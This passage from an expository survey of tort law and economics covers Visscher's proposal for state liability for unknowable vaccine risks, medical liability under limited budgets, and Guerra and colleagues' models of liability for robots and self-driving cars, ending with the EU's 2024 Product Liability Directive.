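In Visscher's view, the public pays for unknowable dangers whether vaccine makers or the state is liable. If the makers are liable, they add the expected cost to the price, and the public pays it through health insurance premiums. If the state is liable, taxpayers pay, but the vaccine arrives on time.

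He attached two conditions. First, makers must finish the normal tests after the early release, and state cover applies only to vaccines sold before those tests are complete. Dangers the tests reveal are no longer unknowable, so the makers must act on them. Second, the price must fall, because the makers carry less risk. Visscher pointed to a newspaper report that AstraZeneca would get better protection than other companies because it was offering its first orders at cost price. The savings could help cover later claims.

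### Hindsight and the needs of victims

This division of liability depends on courts being able to tell afterwards which dangers were knowable. By the time of a trial, everyone knows about the side effect, and the study that would have found it may look cheap and obvious. According to the 2016 article, judging by the information available at the time can lead to too little research, judging by what emerged later can lead to too much, and the better approach depends on the case. Under the vaccine plan, the maker would pay if the danger was knowable and the state would pay if it was not. Their interests would therefore be opposed, and a victim could be caught in their dispute for years.

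In a footnote, Visscher sets aside compensation as a possible goal, along with the question of whether a compensation fund would serve victims better. His proposal for state cover changes who pays a successful claim, but victims must still prove that the vaccine was defective and caused their harm. Visscher notes that if the development-risk defence succeeds, there is no liability for the state to take over. Someone harmed by a side effect that nobody could have discovered would then get nothing from the maker or the state. Yet if society should pay for rushing the vaccine, this person has a strong case for public money.

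Elsewhere, Visscher and his co-authors discuss other ways to compensate victims, such as insurance that victims hold themselves. This insurance pays out whether or not anyone is liable, and insurers may find it easier to offer when the risks are new. The 2018 chapter is sceptical of compensation funds for old harms when those who caused them have disappeared, because making today's firms pay for what others did prevents no harm. It presents general taxation as easier to defend in those cases, unless an identifiable group, such as tobacco companies, contributed to the harm.

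### Hospitals with limited budgets

Public money raises another problem when the potential injurer depends on it. In *Medical liability under limited resources*, Faure and Visscher (2026) ask whether the law should require less care from healthcare providers whose resources are scarce. These providers may have to choose between treating more people with less care and fewer people with more care.

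For hospitals with a fixed budget, they prefer negligence. Under strict liability, a hospital would spend part of its budget on damages for losses that were too expensive to prevent. A hospital with €1 million can treat 1,000 patients at €1,000 each, but only 909 if damages for unavoidable complications add €100 per treatment. In his earlier article on medical devices, Visscher favoured strict liability for doctors and hospitals, partly because they could pass the cost on through their prices, which a hospital with a fixed budget cannot do.

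Under a negligence rule, patients who suffer unavoidable complications bear their own losses. Claims are also harder to prove, because patients rarely know exactly what happened during treatment. Faure and Visscher would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that the provider has to show it took enough care.

They also argue that society should decide collectively how to ration care, through clear guidelines that the parties involved agree on, rather than leave the decision to individual doctors "at the bedside". This partly answers an objection from an older American debate. Morreim's *Stratified Scarcity and Unfair Liability* describes Furrow's view that doctors should not be able to use cost as an excuse for substandard care. Furrow argued that spending limits need not lower quality, since unnecessary tests and treatments also injure patients. With collective guidelines, doctors would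 not have to make personal judgments about cost. But the guidelines would strongly influence what counts as enough care, so hospitals and insurers would have good reason to lobby over them.

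## How does this work bear on liability for AI and robots?

Visscher appears to have published nothing on AI, robots, algorithms or self-driving cars, and no title on Erasmus University Rotterdam's list of his recent work mentions them. His documented links to the subject are through two other people, whose conclusions are their own. Alice Guerra, whose doctorate he supervised, later wrote about liability for robots, and Faure has written about liability for AI.

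Guerra, an economist at the University of Bologna, defended her dissertation in Rotterdam on 8 December 2015. Visscher and Francesco Parisi supervised it, with Emanuela Carbonara as co-supervisor. The dissertation was part of the European Doctorate in Law and Economics, which Bologna, Hamburg and Rotterdam ran together.

Guerra (2015), in *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, studies four problems, including who should bear the loss when everyone involved took enough care. The law usually puts the whole loss on one side, but Guerra finds that splitting it can work better, for example when both parties' activities are equally risky. Splitting may also raise the cost of running the system, a point on which the dissertation cites Visscher's discussion of the three categories of accident cost. A chapter on evidence argues that injurers should sometimes have to prove that they took care,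 for instance when they are better placed than victims to install a recording device. The dissertation also includes an experiment in which most participants gave up more money to avoid being the victim of an accident than to avoid causing one, even when victims received full compensation.

The fourth study, "Tort Law for Robots", is joint work with Daniel Pi. Its acknowledgements list Visscher among those who gave comments, so he knew the work but did not necessarily agree with it.

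### How much care should the user of a machine take?

Guerra and Pi consider machines that are at least as safe as the people they replace. They assume that automation is a substitute for human care, so the better a car drives itself, the less the person behind the wheel can add. In their model, society wants to minimise

x + a + p(f) × L, where f = βx + γa.

Here x is the user's spending on care, a is the spending on automation, and L is the loss from an accident. The chance of an accident, p, falls as the combined safety f rises. The number γ measures how well the automation works, and β measures how much the user's care still contributes, which falls as automation increases.

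The law should therefore require less care from the user of a more automated machine. Suppose watching the road costs a driver 50 per trip. In an ordinary car, watching prevents 100 in expected harm, so a driver who looks away is negligent under the Hand formula. If automation has removed most of the danger and watching prevents only another 20, a driver who looks away is not negligent. A court that kept the old standard would make drivers keep watching, which would remove much of the reason to buy an automated car.

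The standard also depends on what the machine was doing at the time. If a self-parking car hits a pedestrian while it is parking itself, the driver should face a lower standard. If the driver is steering, the parking system does not change the standard.

Automated machines can also record how much people use them. Courts normally cannot judge this "activity level", but with such records they could treat excessive use as negligent. Guerra and Pi warn that buyers could avoid this limit by sticking with manual machines, so they would consider it only for technology that is compulsory or already widespread, such as aircraft autopilots.

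In their model, the user can contribute nothing under full automation, so the required care falls to zero and victims bear every loss. Guerra and Pi acknowledge that negligence then amounts to no liability.

They also treat the manufacturer and the user as a single injurer. They argue that liability works like a tax on the product and that, in a competitive market where both sides know the risks, the two share it through the price regardless of who pays first. But under negligence, neither pays anything once the user has met the standard of care. The manufacturer and user then have a reason to pay for automation that saves the user effort, but liability gives them no reason to make the machine safer for bystanders.

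### Making the manufacturer pay for the remaining accidents

The later work fills this gap by combining negligence for the people who use or encounter a robot with strict liability for its manufacturer. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, call the rule "manufacturer residual liability". It covers accidents that result from a robot's own decision while a human operator still has some control. The rule applies, for example, if a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and cuts it out. It does not cover brake failure in a self-driving car, because the brakes could also have failed with a human driver.

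| Who took too little care? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|
| Only the operator | The operator |
| Only the victim | The victim |
| Both | The operator, the victim or both, depending on the version of negligence |
| Neither | The manufacturer |

An operator can be negligent by ignoring the robot's warnings, skipping maintenance or using the robot in weather it cannot handle. Operators take care because they risk paying for the whole loss if they are negligent and pay nothing otherwise. Victims have the same reason to be careful. The manufacturer can therefore expect to pay for every accident that still happens, and can reduce that bill by designing a safer robot.

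In a simplified version of the model, the expected loss is A/r. The manufacturer spends r on research, and A combines how much people use the robot and expose themselves to it, the underlying chance of an accident, and the size of the loss. The manufacturer minimises

r + A/r,

which is also what society wants it to minimise. Suppose A is 100 and the amounts are in millions of euros. Research of 5 leaves an expected loss of 20, research of 10 leaves 10, and research of 20 leaves 5. The totals are 25, 20 and 25, so the manufacturer spends 10.

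Courts do not have to work out that figure. If manufacturers were liable only for negligence, a judge would have to decide how much research was enough, and Guerra and colleagues doubt that judges could. Visscher prefers strict liability for harmful products partly for the same reason.

Expected damages also become part of the cost of each robot. This makes dangerous robots more expensive to sell, so buyers who know nothing about safety get a safer robot by choosing the cheaper one. This step is the weakest in the argument because the paper assumes perfect competition, which pushes the price down to the cost of supplying one more robot. That price would not cover the fixed cost of research. The result holds only if manufacturers can charge enough to pay for their research.

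The rule does not by itself control how much people use robots. Careful operators and victims pay nothing, so both have too high an activity level. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to partly solve this by recording use and charging for it, for instance by the mile. In the earlier driving example, the victim bore 100 in expected harm per trip under negligence, so a careful driver made a trip that was not worth its full cost. If the manufacturer of a self-driving car added a fee of 100 to cover the damages it expected to pay, the driver would stay at home, as under strict liability.

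Manufacturers cannot charge a pedestrian they have no contract with, so victims' activity levels remain too high. The authors therefore call the rule second-best. They think victims' activity matters less for safety than the design and use of the robot, but accept that this is an empirical question.

The 2015 chapter held that it hardly matters whether the manufacturer or the user is liable, but the 2021 paper holds that it matters a great deal. The conclusions differ because, in the later paper, operators cannot judge a robot's safety when they buy it and would not pay extra for it anyway, since taking care is enough to protect them from liability. A manufacturer can pass its costs on to operators through prices and fees, but operators have no comparable way to make the manufacturer do more research.

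### Old robots, missing manufacturers and evidence

Old robots stay in use after safer ones appear. Under the proposed rule, manufacturers would keep paying for accidents caused by the old robots, so they would have a reason to offer free updates, set expiry dates or lease robots instead of selling them. Guerra and colleagues expect the heaviest users to upgrade first, because a safer robot saves them the most effort.

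None of this works if the manufacturer has gone out of business. The authors suggest that courts could then treat using an obsolete robot as negligent, or that inspectors could withdraw it from use. The same problem arises if the manufacturer still exists but cannot pay for the harm.

The rule also changes who looks for evidence. A victim who can collect from the manufacturer has little reason to prove that the operator was careless. The manufacturer has a strong reason to do so and can build recording equipment into the robot. This fits the argument in Guerra's dissertation that the burden of proof should depend partly on who can best record what happened. But the manufacturer would then hold the data that determines its own liability, so the rule would work fairly only if victims and operators could also see that data.

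The rule resembles Visscher's proposal for medical devices, which combines strict liability for makers with a reduced claim for careless patients. Unlike his proposal, it does not require the product to be defective. Visscher notes in the vaccine article that strict product liability is not absolute liability, partly because it covers only defective products. Under Guerra and colleagues' rule, a manufacturer would be liable for harm caused when its robot meets a situation its designers did not foresee, even though the robot may have no defect in the legal sense.

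### Objections to strict liability

Steven Shavell, whose criteria Visscher uses to compare regulation with liability, proposed another form of strict liability for automated vehicles in 2020, in which damages would go to the state. Because victims would bear their own losses, they would have a reason to limit their exposure to risk, which they lack under the manufacturer rule. Guerra and colleagues reply that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue, so the rule might go unenforced. They also want injured people to be compensated.

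Another objection to any rule that makes manufacturers pay more is that damages raise prices, which slows the spread of machines that may be safer than people. Guerra's dissertation quotes a 2013 estimate that self-driving technology in half of American vehicles could save 9,600 lives a year. Nobody is liable for deaths in ordinary cars that a cheaper automated car would have prevented. Visscher made the same point about vaccines that never reach the market.

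The American legal scholar Ryan Calo went further in 2010 and suggested immunity for robot manufacturers and insurance for users. In 2012, Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor considered whether such protection would give manufacturers less reason to keep improving safety. Visscher's distinction between knowable and unknowable dangers offers a position between full liability and full immunity, although he drew it for drug companies.

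In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so the law must still give the people involved a reason to prevent harm. They look for suitable liability rules for the different parties involved, from development to use, and warn that European policymakers may choose inefficient ones. Shu Li, the first author, studies AI liability at Visscher's law school, according to Erasmus School of Law's *In conversation with Shu Li*.

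Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) also examine how liability affects producers, users and bystanders. They make recommendations for product liability and for a European framework covering the owners and users of AI.

The degree of human control matters for all these proposals. A rule about the operator's care has no effect if the operator can do nothing to prevent an accident. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots from their model for this reason. For such a robot, their rule would amount to strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

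### A self-driving car on a slippery road

Visscher has not applied his test for unknown risks to AI, so the following example is inferred from his general arguments. In a situation from Guerra's dissertation, a human driver knows from experience that a stretch of road is unusually slippery, but a self-driving car lacks this information. Suppose the car skids there and injures a pedestrian. Under Visscher's test, the danger was knowable if the research needed to find it would have cost less than its expected benefit.

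Before the launch, the manufacturer could have surveyed road surfaces for €8 million. There was a 25% chance that the surfaces would be a serious problem for the car, causing €20 million in harm that a €4 million software change would prevent. Finding the problem would therefore save €16 million, but at a 25% chance the expected benefit of the survey was only €4 million. The survey was not worth its cost, so the danger counted as unknowable.

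A year later the cars have recorded thousands of skids, and analysing the records costs €0.5 million. Suppose half of the possible harm still lies ahead. The software change would now save €6 million if the problem is real, so the expected benefit of the analysis is €1.5 million. The danger has become knowable, although the cars and the road are the same. The manufacturer should study the records and correct the software. If it does not, it should pay for the accidents that follow.

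This part of the test suits AI well. A company that collects data from its cars and can update them remotely is in a similar position to the vaccine makers that Visscher expected to keep testing after an early release, and it often learns faster than they do.

Accidents from the first year are harder to deal with. Visscher supports state cover for Covid-19 vaccines because society was in a hurry for them, but that reason does not apply if a carmaker chose its own launch date. If neither the state nor the manufacturer is liable, the pedestrian bears the loss. Under the rule of Guerra and colleagues, the manufacturer would pay for accidents in both periods, and no court would have to decide when the danger became knowable. However, that rule may keep a useful car off the market, just as it may keep a useful vaccine off the market.

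The test is hardest to apply when deciding how specifically to describe the danger. The manufacturer could not have known about this particular road, but everyone knows that roads can be slippery. A narrow description makes almost any failure of an AI system look unknowable, because such systems meet countless unusual situations, while a broad one makes almost every failure look known. Visscher's formula compares the costs and benefits of a study once someone has specified what the study is looking for, but it does not determine how specific that should be.

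Another difficulty is that a software update can introduce a danger that the car did not have when the customer bought it, whereas a vaccine stays the same after the injection. It makes sense to apply the test again to each update, asking what the manufacturer could have found out before sending it. This is harder if the system also learns from its surroundings or if the owner alters it, because the manufacturer may no longer be best able to do the research.

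### What EU law now provides

The 2024 Product Liability Directive deals with some of these problems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and keeps strict liability for defects. It also keeps the development-risk defence, but extends the relevant period beyond the sale for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer that controls updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later if its own update caused the defect or it failed to supply a necessary safety update. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later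 that year. In a 2025 article, Li and Faure ask whether the EU needs such a directive. Without it, claims against careless users of AI still depend mainly on national tort law.
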